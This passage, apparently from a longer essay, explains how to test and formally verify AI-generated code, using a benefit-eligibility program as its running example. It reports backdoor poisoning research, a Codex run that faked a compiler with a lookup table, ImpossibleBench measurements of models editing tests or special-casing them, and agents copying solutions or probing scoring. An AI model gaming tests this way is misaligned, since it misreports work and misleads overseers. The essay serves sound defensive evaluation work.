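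In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The result had sign-up forms but no working access control, so anyone could open the administration page. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws. Websites for a football fan club also had flaws, but much milder ones.

CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause, but it thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write insecure code on purpose. It suggests that training for political conformity may have given these words negative associations, which affected unrelated work. That is plausible, but the experiment shows only that the wording had an effect.

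To check for this, a tester can keep the task fixed, change the irrelevant words and compare how often the resulting programs are flawed. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2% at the usual 5% significance level requires about 410 programs for each wording. That is practical for a company assessing a generator, but not for an official who wants one script. The official can instead leave the town's name and other unnecessary details out of the request. If a program already exists, the official can request another from a neutral description and run the same security tests on both.

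### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also create a tendency deliberately. Models learn from text on the public web, so they may be able to plant documents there that train a model to misbehave when its input contains a particular phrase, called a trigger. This hidden response is called a backdoor, and the model behaves normally without the trigger.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, the trigger and then gibberish. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger, while 100 were not. For the largest models, 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker must control a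 certain percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text.

In other experiments, the trigger made models switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests. None of these backdoors made a model write insecure code, so the danger to generated programs is an inference. The strongest commercial models are also probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, and go through further training. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text, the language-switching backdoor slowly weakened.

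Varying the wording of requests is unlikely to reveal a deliberate backdoor. The tester would have to guess the trigger, and Souly and colleagues found that models mostly behaved normally when given a similar phrase. Checking the generated program is more useful, because any flaw a poisoned generator introduces is in the code, where the usual scans and tests apply.

Tests can still miss a flaw that rarely has an effect. Suppose the benefit program approves every application whose reference number ends in 7731. If the last four digits are random, a test with 1,000 applications has about a 90% chance of including no such number. A person reading the program would probably notice the line, because nothing in the rule corresponds to it. The reader should be able to match every condition, constant and network address in the code to part of the specification, and should ask for anything left over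 to be removed. This works for a short script, but a trained network has no such line to read, so hidden behaviour is much harder to find.

### Models trained on generated data

Sometimes the artifact is itself a model trained on examples that the generator produced, and errors in those examples pass into it. If the generator labels 10,000 past benefit applications and wrongly refuses borderline applicants under 25, a model trained on those labels will tend to refuse them too. This can happen with any kind of model, including a simple decision tree. The paired-attribute test works on the finished model just as it does on code. The tester can also give the generator pairs of applications to label, which may reveal the bias before training.

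A model can also pass on a trait through data with no visible connection to it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on those numbers. The student sometimes acquired the obsession, giving answers such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" when asked about its favourite animal. The training data never mentioned cats, so reading or filtering it for the trait would not have helped.

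Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student came from the same base model, the network that developers start from before specialised training. This suggests that the numbers carry traces of the teacher's network that affect only a student with a similar one. A decision tree trained on a language model's labels shares no base model with it, so it should be safe from this effect, though not from errors in the labels.

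Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Experiments have found it in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 family and small open models. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its training service, which makes the results for its models harder to interpret.

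Anyone who trains a language model on generated data should record the base models of both teacher and student. If the two match, the tester can train a second student on data for the same task from a teacher with a different base model. Both students should then answer questions unrelated to the task, because a test of number sequences would not reveal a trait like a fondness for cats.

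## Testing on cases the generator has not seen

In a *held-out test*, the generator has seen neither the input nor the answer, in training or while working, so it can't have fitted the artifact to them. Testing an artifact in this way takes five steps:

1. Write the tests from the requirement, without looking at the generated code.
2. Keep the tests from the generator.
3. Choose inputs where mistakes are likely, and add random ones.
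4. Run the artifact in isolation.
5. Measure how good the tests are at catching faults.

### Writing tests from the requirement

An *example test* pairs one input with its expected answer. For instance, a family of three with an income of 2,000 should qualify. The tester should work out the expected answer from the rule, because an answer taken from the program may repeat the program's error.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that when language models wrote tests from faulty code, only about 3% of the tests exposed the fault. Many of the others passed on the faulty code and would have failed on the repaired version.

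Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026), in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs*, distinguish between triggering a fault and detecting it, both of which a test must do. A test triggers a fault if the faulty program's output differs from a correct program's. It detects the fault only if the expected answer also differs from the faulty output. The family at 2,000 always triggers the flaw in the benefit program, but a test whose expected answer is a refusal doesn't detect it.

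Hamidi and colleagues collected 6,066 faulty programs written by five models and tested them with suites that a model had also written. The suites triggered roughly a third of the faults and detected 1% to 2% of them. These faults were unusually hard to find because the researchers had started with 73,785 faulty programs, discarded 43,272 that ordinary tests would easily expose, and kept only the hardest of the rest for each task and model. Most faults in generated code are therefore easier to catch than these figures suggest.

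In a further trial, the model wrote new expected answers from the task description and the test input, without seeing the code. Detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average and reached 28.6% in the best case. The gain appeared only in suites selected by one of three methods, which is odd because better answers should help regardless of the method. It is still safest to have a model suggest the inputs and a person work out the answers.

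### Keeping the tests from the generator

A generator that can see the tests can write code that passes them but does little else. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks. The agents could run visible tests of single features as often as they liked. Held-out tests then used the same features in combination.

In one run, OpenAI's coding agent Codex had to write a C compiler. It wrote a program that looked up the correct outputs for the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure around the agent chose the lookup program over the real compiler because it compared only visible scores.

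Such tricks were rare. More often, features that worked on their own failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, partly because its code for grouping records couldn't use columns that came from joining two tables. *SpecBench* counts the whole gap between visible and held-out scores as "reward hacking", but *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of gaming. Whatever the cause, visible scores were a poor guide to quality, and the worst gaps were larger for larger programs.

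Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured how readily models write code to pass the tests instead of doing the written task. They altered the tests in two existing benchmarks to contradict the written task, for example by changing an expected answer from 2 to 3. The instructions told the models to follow the written task and to stop if the tests were wrong. A program that did the written task correctly would fail the altered tests, so every pass counted as cheating.

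On 349 tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases when one expected answer was wrong, and in 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On self-contained programming problems with one wrong answer, it cheated in only 2.9%. Some models edited the tests despite instructions not to, and others wrote code that treated the tested cases specially. All the models date from 2025, so these rates may not apply to current ones. The comparison of countermeasures is more useful:

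| Countermeasure | Effect |
|---|---|
| Hide the tests | Cheating fell almost to zero, but models also solved fewer ordinary tasks |
| Let models read the tests but not change them | Cheating by editing tests stopped, and other kinds continued |
| Allow one submission, without feedback | Average cheating was 33%, against 38% with repeated attempts |
| Give strict instructions | GPT-5's rate fell from 92% to 1% on self-contained problems, but only from 66% to 54% on real projects |
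| Let the model stop and ask for a person | GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9%, with much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |

Hiding tests from the generator lowers its performance, but the tester can easily reduce this loss by sharing a few example tests and keeping the rest hidden.

Feedback gradually reveals hidden tests. If the tester reports that the program fails for a family of three at 2,000, the generator can add a special case for that family and leave the other household sizes wrong. Even a bare "failed" gives the generator some information. Once the generator has received a test's result, the tester should treat that test as visible and replace it with a new one.

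### Tests and answers in the training data

The generator may also have seen a test during training, which is a serious problem for public benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model receives a problem description and the project's code, and hidden tests check its repair. OpenAI helped create this benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026.

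OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. First, models had been trained on some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. On one task, the hidden tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the project's later release notes.

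The second reason is that many tests were wrong. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need, such as a function with a particular name. In another 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the task description didn't specify. The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the full benchmark, but the total may be higher because OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 had trouble with.

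OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. For 9.4% of the tasks, the human reviewers' most common complaint was that weak tests let incomplete repairs pass. Weak tests are more dangerous than overly strict ones for someone deciding whether to use a program, because a person can investigate a rejection, but a fault that passes the tests goes unnoticed.

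A town can avoid contamination by making up its own test cases. If a government website gives worked examples of the benefit rule, those examples may be in the model's training data, so the tester should use different numbers.

### Choosing the inputs

Mistakes are most likely where the required behaviour changes. For the benefit rule, the tester should try each household size at its limit, one unit below and one unit above. With sizes from one to six, that makes 18 example tests.

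The tests should also include inputs that the program ought to reject. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision. The compiler passed a standard suite of more than 900 test programs, which checked only that valid programs worked, but it scored 83.3% on the held-out tests in *SpecBench*. Most of the failures came from invalid programs that the compiler accepted, such as one that passed three values to a function that takes two.

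In *property-based testing*, the tester states a property that must hold for every permitted input, and a tool generates inputs and looks for a violation. Nobody has to work out the correct answer for each input. For example, adding one person and 400 of income to a household should never change the decision. A program that treats every household of more than four people as if it had four violates this property, because it accepts four people with an income of 2,300 and refuses five with 2,700. But the program with "less than" would pass however many inputs the tool tried, because its limit still rises by 400 for each added person.

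*Fuzzing* runs a program on many random or malformed inputs, usually to find crashes. Many fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and vary it further. A fuzzer might find that the benefit program crashes when the income field is blank, but it would miss the wrong refusal at 2,000, because the program doesn't crash there. Fuzzing is useful even for a program with a formal proof, since it can test parts that the proof doesn't cover.

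*Differential testing* runs the artifact and a trusted older program on the same inputs and reports every difference. The older program is the oracle, so a fuzzer can supply thousands of inputs without anyone working out the correct outputs. *Hardening Linux's C Code* (Klaus, 2026) describes how the company Runtime Verification used this method on the part of Linux that reads the descriptions video devices send. The company rewrote this part with the help of language models in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. After it fixed one mistake in the Rust version, the two versions agreed on all 54,019 inputs. To confirm that the method could reveal a serious flaw, the company put an old vulnerability back into both versions. On the same input, the C version wrote outside its permitted memory and the Rust version stopped safely.

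One disagreement, over the size of a buffer, arose instead because the testers had compiled the old code with different settings from those Linux uses. With Linux's settings, both versions produced the same number, but the testers found that it was wrong. The calculation could exceed the largest number the program can store and wrap round to a much smaller one, sometimes zero. The new version had copied this error, so no comparison between the two could have exposed it.

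A town that still has its old benefit program can use it in the same way. If the rule has since changed, the tester has to work out which differences are due to the change.

### What random tests can show

Boundary tests look for particular mistakes, while random tests can put a limit on how often the artifact fails. Suppose the artifact is wrong in a share p of the cases it will meet, and the tester draws n cases independently from the same population. The chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

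(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If the true rate were higher than this, a run without failures would have a less than 5% chance. After n tests with no failures, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For 1,000 tests the limit is 0.3%. To get it down to one in a million takes about three million tests. (Predictive models need different sample sizes, because even good ones make some errors.)

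For the benefit rule, take household sizes from 1 to 6 and whole-number incomes from 0 to 5,000. There are 6 × 5,001 = 30,006 possible cases, and the program with "less than" is wrong in six of them, one for each size. The failure rate is 6/30,006, or 1 in 5,001. If every case is equally likely, the chance that n random tests find the flaw is 1 − (5,000/5,001)ⁿ:

| Random tests | Chance of finding the flaw |
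|---|---|
| 100 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 18% |
| 10,000 | 86% |
| 15,000 | 95% |

One test at the limit finds it. Running all 30,006 cases would also find it and would take a computer very little time, but the tester would need an oracle for every case. With more inputs, such as dates and other sources of income, there are soon too many combinations to test.

The calculation assumes that all incomes are equally common, but many people receive round amounts or fixed pensions. If 1% of households in the town had an income exactly at their limit, the program would be wrong for that 1%, and a random sample of 1,000 from the town's records would almost certainly include at least one of them. The limit of 3/n applies only to the population that the tester sampled. It does not apply to the 54,019 matching results from the Linux test, because a fuzzer does not choose inputs according to how often they occur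 in practice.

Each program must also get fresh tests. Suppose a generator submits 20 programs, each wrong in 0.3% of cases, and the tester runs each on 1,000 random cases. Each program has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the tester accepts the first program that passes, the claim of 95% confidence is false. Testing that program on another 1,000 cases would usually reveal its errors.

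The limit holds even for a program built to mislead, as long as the tester draws the cases in secret and the program can't distinguish a test from ordinary use.

### Running the artifact in isolation

The artifact should run in a *sandbox*, a closed environment with no network access and only the files it needs. The expected answers stay outside. A separate program written or checked by the tester sends in the inputs, collects the outputs and compares them with the answers, so the artifact can't read the answers or change the verdict. Each test should start from a clean copy, because results saved from one run could affect the next. A time limit stops programs that would otherwise never finish.

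If the artifact normally fetches data from elsewhere, the tester has to provide a substitute. For the benefit program, this would be a simulated tax office server. In some tests the server should fail to respond, to check whether the program treats missing incomes as zero.

An agent needs isolation while it writes the artifact, too. The testing company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Agents may also look for information about the tests themselves. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation into a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents under evaluation tried to learn how the scoring worked.

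### Measuring the strength of the tests

The simplest measure of a test suite is *coverage*, the share of the program that the tests run. Statement coverage counts individual instructions, and branch coverage counts the possible outcomes of each decision. Low coverage shows that part of the program is untested, but high coverage is only weak evidence that the program is correct. The benefit program needs only one comparison. Tests of a family of three with incomes of 1,500 and 2,500 produce both outcomes, so statement and branch coverage are both 100%, but the tests miss the flaw.

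*Mutation testing* measures more directly whether the tests can catch faults. A tool makes many copies of the program, plants one small fault in each, and runs the tests on every copy. The mutation score is the share of these copies, called mutants, that fail at least one test. Here are five mutants of a correct benefit program, with tests on a family of three:

| Planted fault | Incomes 1,500 and 2,500 | With 2,000 and 2,001 added |
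|---|---|---|
| "at most" becomes "less than" | missed | caught |
| "at most" becomes "at least" | caught | caught |
| n − 1 becomes n | missed | caught |
| n − 1 becomes n + 1 | caught | caught |
| 400 per extra member is subtracted | caught | caught |

The first two tests catch three of the five faults, a score of 60%. The test at 2,000 catches the first fault. The third fault raises the limit to 2,400, so the program wrongly accepts the family at 2,001.

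Mutation testing can help even if the original program is faulty. Suppose the artifact uses "less than" and passes the tests at 1,500 and 2,500. One of the mutants will use "at most" instead, and it will also pass. This shows that no test distinguishes the two versions, so the tester can look up the rule, add a test at the limit and find the flaw.

No test can catch a mutant that behaves exactly like the original. For example, if incomes are whole numbers, "less than the limit plus one" means the same as "at most the limit". Someone has to identify these mutants before treating a score below 100% as a weakness in the tests.

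The evidence that a high mutation score means a good suite is weaker for generated code than for human code. In the experiment by Hamidi and colleagues, suites selected for their mutation score triggered 32% of the hard faults, compared with 33% for statement coverage and 39% for branch coverage. The researchers suggest that models make different mistakes from people, and that the planted faults don't resemble the models' mistakes. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage could be a moderately good guide to the strength of model-written tests when the model had seen correct code, but not necessarily when it had seen faulty code. Both scores are more useful for finding missing tests than for deciding that a suite is good enough.

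### Faulty code that passes hidden tests

Benchmark tests can be too weak to catch wrong code. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) introduced EvalPlus, which added many automatically generated test inputs to HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems. The new inputs exposed a significant amount of wrong code that had passed the original tests.

The problem persists with stronger models and larger tasks. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Verified. Its repairs passed the hidden tests on 425 of the 500 tasks (85.0%). For each of these repairs, a language model auditor then tried to write a new test that the repair would fail and the original human repair would pass. It succeeded for 134 (about 31.5%), which left 291 of the 500 tasks (58.2%) counted as solved. Some of the 134 repairs may be acceptable, because a vague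 problem description can allow behaviour that differs from the original repair. The auditor may also have missed errors in the other 291.

Experienced reviewers also reject code that passes its tests. In *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three projects from SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers decide which changes a project accepts. Nearly all the AI-written changes had passed the hidden tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, and they did not know which changes were written by people.

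The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, so their decisions were inconsistent. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below their test pass rates, and maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

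The models had no chance to respond to criticism, which human programmers usually get. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better. Many objections concerned style or project conventions, which may not matter to a town that wants a single script. But the maintainers rejected other changes because they broke existing code or failed to solve the problem, even though they had passed the hidden tests.

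## Proving that generated code meets its specification

Running the benefit program on every possible case becomes impractical once it adds up several incomes per household. A proof can still cover every case because it is based on the program's text and doesn't require running it.

### How a program proof works

Suppose the program receives the household size n and a list of m incomes in whole units. It adds up the incomes and compares the total with the limit:

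```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < m:
    total = total + incomes[i]
    i = i + 1
return total <= 1200 + 400 * (n - 1)
```

The precondition is that n is at least 1 and no income is negative. The postcondition is that the program returns "true" if and only if the incomes sum to at most 1,200 + 400(n − 1).

The loop is the difficult part. It can run any number of times, so a proof can't follow it pass by pass. Instead the proof uses a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the first pass and remains true after each one. Here the invariant is that i lies between 0 and m, and that total is the sum of the first i incomes. A verification tool combines the program, the specification and the invariant into *proof obligations*, which are logical statements that together guarantee the postcondition:

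1. The invariant holds at the start. Both total and i are 0, and the sum of no incomes is 0.
2. Each pass preserves it. If total is the sum of the first i incomes, adding the next income gives the sum of the first i + 1.
3. The loop ends. The number of incomes left, m − i, falls by one on each pass and can't go below zero.
4. The answer is right. When the loop ends, i equals m, so total is the sum of all the incomes, and the last line compares it with the limit as the postcondition requires.

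Each obligation covers all permitted values at once. The second holds for a list of three incomes and for a list of three million.

Now suppose the generator wrote "less than" in the last line. The first three obligations still hold, but the fourth requires this to be true for every permitted household:

total < 1,200 + 400(n − 1) if and only if total ≤ 1,200 + 400(n − 1)

For three people with a total of 2,000, the left side is false and the right side is true. The obligation is therefore false and has no valid proof, so a sound checker will reject any proof the generator submits, even if nobody thought to test a family exactly at the limit.

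The specification needs both directions of "if and only if". A weaker one might require only that every approved household has an income at or below the limit. The faulty program satisfies this, because it approves only households with incomes below the limit. A program that refuses everyone also satisfies it.

A model doesn't need to be trustworthy to write a proof, because the checker rejects any step that doesn't follow from earlier ones by a fixed set of rules. The model can even supply the invariant, since a false one makes a proof obligation fail. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, considers proofs one of the best uses of language models because the checker rejects nonsense and the model has to try again. This check doesn't cover the specification, so someone other than the model has to write or check it.

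### Automatic solvers and proof assistants

Tools such as Dafny, a programming language with verification built in, and Verus, which adds verification to Rust, handle most of the obligations automatically. The programmer writes the preconditions, postconditions and invariants, and the tool passes the negation of each resulting obligation to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true. Any such values would make the obligation false, so if the solver establishes that there are none, the obligation holds. For the faulty benefit program, a solver should quickly find a counterexample such as one person with an income of 1,200.

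According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), programmers often still have to help the automated verifier by adding invariants and intermediate assertions, which takes knowledge of logic that most of them lack. Language models can now suggest these annotations, and the solver rejects the ones that don't work.

In a proof assistant such as Lean or Rocq, the author instead builds an explicit proof for the kernel to check. The statement to prove for the original, single-income program looks like this in Lean:

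```
theorem benefit_correct (n x : Nat) (h : 1 ≤ n) :
    qualifies n x = true ↔ x ≤ 1200 + 400 * (n - 1)
```

It means that for all whole numbers n and x, with n at least 1, the program `qualifies` returns "true" exactly when x is at most the limit. With a little help, an official could check these two lines against the rule without reading the proof.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues for small kernels in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* A kernel of a few thousand lines is short enough for people to audit completely, and independent versions in other languages can cross-check it. With a solver-based tool, the trusted base normally includes the solver and the translation of the program into formulas, both much larger than such a kernel. De Moura adds that a bare pass or fail gives an AI model little information, and that proofs often break when the solver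 changes or when someone rewords a specification without changing its meaning.

De Moura has an obvious interest in the comparison, but Ma and colleagues, whose SWE-Proof benchmark supports both kinds of tool, describe a similar trade-off. Solvers are faster, but the user can do little if one runs out of time, whereas in Lean an agent can keep working on the missing steps.

### What a failed proof attempt shows

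A proof attempt can fail because the program is wrong, because the invariant is too weak, or because the prover needed more time or skill.

The invariant "total is at least 0" holds throughout the loop in the correct benefit program, but it doesn't connect total with the incomes. A solver given only this invariant could still set total to 0 after the program has added 900 and 600. It would then report a counterexample in which the program approves a person with an income of 1,500, although the limit is 1,200. The real program would compute a total of 1,500 and refuse the application.

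Running the program on the suggested household shows whether the flaw is real. For the faulty version, the solver might suggest a family of three with incomes of 1,200 and 800. The program refuses them, which confirms the flaw. An agent can also try to prove the opposite of the original statement, that the program gives some household the wrong answer. One such household is enough to prove this, and the checker can confirm the proof like any other.

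Sometimes neither proof is found. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program and specification, whether the program meets the specification. A program without either proof may still be correct, but anyone who wants to use it needs other evidence.

### Anthropic and Theorem's proofs for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the most extensive recent test of AI-written proofs about programs. Anthropic worked with Theorem, a start-up that, according to VentureBeat, makes verification tools for systems engineers. The test used code from existing open-source libraries, not AI-generated code, but the method works the same way on both.

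Each library already had at least one fuzz harness, a short program that feeds input to the library so that a fuzzer can look for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz service runs these harnesses continuously. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the project turned the harnesses into theorems. The project compiled each harness and its library into a single program for RISC-V, an open processor design, with added checks that turn invalid memory accesses into crashes. Software then combined the compiled program with formal models of the processor and of Linux processes, and generated a statement that the program never crashes. Nobody wrote any part of this statement by hand. Claude wrote a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checked it.

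The statement covers every input smaller than 64 MB. For each one, the program must end normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion (a check in the code that stops the program if its condition is false). This must hold whatever the modelled operating system returns and however it lays out the memory. Claude proved this for 239 harnesses (entry points) in the 123 libraries. Some harnesses also assert that compressing and then decompressing data returns the original, so their proofs cover that too.

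A typical proof has about 600,000 lines, for a program of about 18,000 machine instructions, and the proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. That is too much text for people to review, but they don't have to, because the kernel checks all of it.

For comparison, people proved by hand that seL4, a small operating system kernel, was correct. According to Kleppmann, as of 2009 the kernel had 8,700 lines of C, and its proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years, or about half a day of work for each line of C. That proof established much more than the absence of crashes. In the new project the main cost was computation, and Lim and colleagues list a lower cost of generating proofs among the improvements needed before verification becomes as routine as fuzzing.

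Claude found hundreds of bugs along the way. Fuzzing was unlikely to find some of them because they appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. One was a buffer overflow (writing past the end of allotted memory) in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Proof has an advantage over fuzzing here because code with a bug that breaks the stated property has no valid proof, however rarely the bug is triggered.

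When Claude found a real bug, it changed the library and proved the new version correct. Being allowed to change the library gave it a way to cheat, since a program that does nothing never crashes. The project therefore penalised changes, gave credit for proving which inputs a change affected, and logged all changes for auditing. Anyone using a library repaired this way should compare it with the original, because proving that it never crashes doesn't show that it still does what it was meant to do.

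The project modelled only programs that run in a single thread, doing one thing at a time, and contain all their code in one file instead of loading shared libraries when they start. The proofs don't cover faults in real hardware. They hold for the compiled RISC-V program, so nobody has to trust the compiler, but they don't cover a copy of the same library compiled for an ordinary PC, which is a different program. PC programs may eventually be covered too. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a complete Linux program for the x86 processors found in most PCs, which are harder to model than RISC-V.

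The more serious limit is that each proof covers only the way its harness uses the library. Lim and colleagues illustrate this with a small library they wrote for the purpose, which lets a program open a block of data and read it in pieces. The reading function should limit each request to the amount of data remaining, but instead limits it to the size of the whole block. If a program reads 40 bytes twice from a block of 64, the second read covers bytes 41 to 80 and runs 16 bytes past the end. The harness reads only once, from the start, where the mistake makes no difference, so the proof that the harness never crashes is valid even though ordinary use of the library triggers the bug.

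Lim and colleagues then counted how many of each library's functions appear in its harness. The average was 22.1% for 29 of the libraries, and the figure for cJSON, a library that reads a common data format, was 6.5%. Their own harnesses turn the input into arbitrary sequences of permitted calls and reach 89.3% on average. Fuzzing with these harnesses exposed new bugs, but proofs about them will be harder because a prover can't follow one fixed sequence of calls. It has to find an invariant for the library's state, such as "the reading position never passes the end of the block". They have published the harnesses as a challenge and have not done the proofs themselves.

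The town would learn very little about its benefit program from the same method, because the program can refuse the family at 2,000 without crashing. *No Room for Bugs* (Hellerstein, 2026) distinguishes universal properties, which every program should have, from properties specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". Anthropic and Theorem could generate their statements automatically because the absence of crashes is a universal property. The benefit limit is specific to the town, so someone has to write it down.

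Tasks that should leave a program's behaviour unchanged are a partial exception, since the old program defines what is correct. In an earlier project, Theorem's *lf-lean*, AI models translated 1,276 statements from a textbook on program logic from Rocq into Lean, and proved each translation equivalent to its original. Software generated all 1,276 specifications. The models handled 97% of the statements without help, and people spent about 15 hours on six hard ones that were holding up the rest. Theorem estimates that the whole job would have taken people 2.75 years. But a translation proved equivalent to its original also keeps the original's mistakes, so if the town's old program used "less than", a verified translation would use it too.

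### Proofs for ordinary programming tasks

The SWE-Proof benchmark tests whether proof can help with everyday repairs to large projects. Ma and colleagues used AI agents to help write formal specifications for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. One task concerns a plotting library that cut off part of a histogram because it miscalculated the bounding box. The specification requires every point to lie inside the box and each side of the box to touch a point. Without the second condition, any box large enough to contain the points would satisfy the specification.

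The researchers modelled only the new or changed code, because proving an entire project correct would take too long. For each existing function that this code calls, they wrote an axiom, an assumption about what the function does, and ran the real function on many inputs to look for violations. They required that the repaired code could be proved correct and that the original faulty code could not. They also planted small faults in the repaired code, and the proofs then failed in nearly all cases.

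Claude Opus 4.8's success rate rose from 85.0% to 95.1% when it was given the specifications. A structured description in ordinary language didn't remove the flaws that hidden tests had missed, so the gain seems to depend on the formal version. However, the comparison favors proof because the agents that wrote the specifications could see the correct repair and the hidden tests, which nobody has when asking for new code. When Opus 4.8 had to write its own specifications, it did no better than without them, and only 56% of them passed an audit.

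The guarantee also depends on assumptions that nobody has proved. The projects are written in Python, but the proofs are about versions of the code in the verification tools' own languages. Ma and colleagues compared the reference repairs with the real Python code on at least 100,000 generated inputs each, which doesn't prove that the two versions always behave the same way. If an axiom describes an existing function wrongly, the proof may hold while the repair fails. The tasks are also small, with an average change of 14 lines in two functions.

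CLEVER, a benchmark from 2025, has 161 short problems adapted from HumanEval. For each problem, the model must write a formal specification in Lean from an English description, prove it equivalent to a reference specification, write a program, and prove that the program meets the reference specification. In the original trial, the best systems completed one of the 161 problems, with a limit of ten minutes per problem.

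*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) repeated the test with agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5. The best agent completed 59 problems. The agents had better tools and different time limits, so the models alone don't explain the result. That count also understates what the agents could do, because 80 of the reference specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings. On problems with sound premises, the agents succeeded in 75.2% to 96.2% of cases.

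When an attempt failed, the agents also had to report that they hadn't found a proof or argue, if possible with a counterexample, that none existed because the specification or the program was wrong. Most of Claude's failures to match a reference specification came from errors in the reference or a different reasonable reading of the English, and few came from an inability to find the proof. However, the functions were short and didn't have to work with a network, database or existing code. The agents also largely judged for themselves whether a generated specification was valid, although the researchers inspected Claude's work.

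### How widely proof can be used

Kleppmann predicted in December 2025 that AI would make formal verification mainstream. He argues that for most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, so few companies pay for proofs. If AI makes proofs cheap, many more become worthwhile, and AI-written code increases the need for them because people can't review it all. He expects writing specifications to become the hard part, but thinks it is far easier than writing proofs by hand.

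De Moura goes further and expects programmers to rebuild most critical software with proofs, starting with cryptography, compression and databases. He argues that tests can be based on the programmer's wrong assumptions, whereas people have to state their assumptions to write a proof. To make specifications easier to write, he suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification for a fast one. His main example is a version of the compression library zlib that Claude wrote in Lean. Claude proved that decompressing compressed data returns the original for any input under one gigabyte. The term "verified" can still easily mislead. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (jmason.ie, 2026) reports two bugs in a verified Lean program, both outside what the proofs cover.

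So far the prediction about cost has held up well. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, agrees that AI has made formal verification mainstream, but objects to the phrase "formally verified software". He argues that people should say which properties of a program have been proved and what the proof assumes. With seL4, readers could rely on peer review and the researchers' reputations to ensure that the proved properties weren't trivial, but these safeguards can't keep up with the volume of AI-written proofs. Keles also thinks that correctness is harder to define the closer software is to its users. Unlike a database, which has precise rules, a good user interface can't be defined by a formula.

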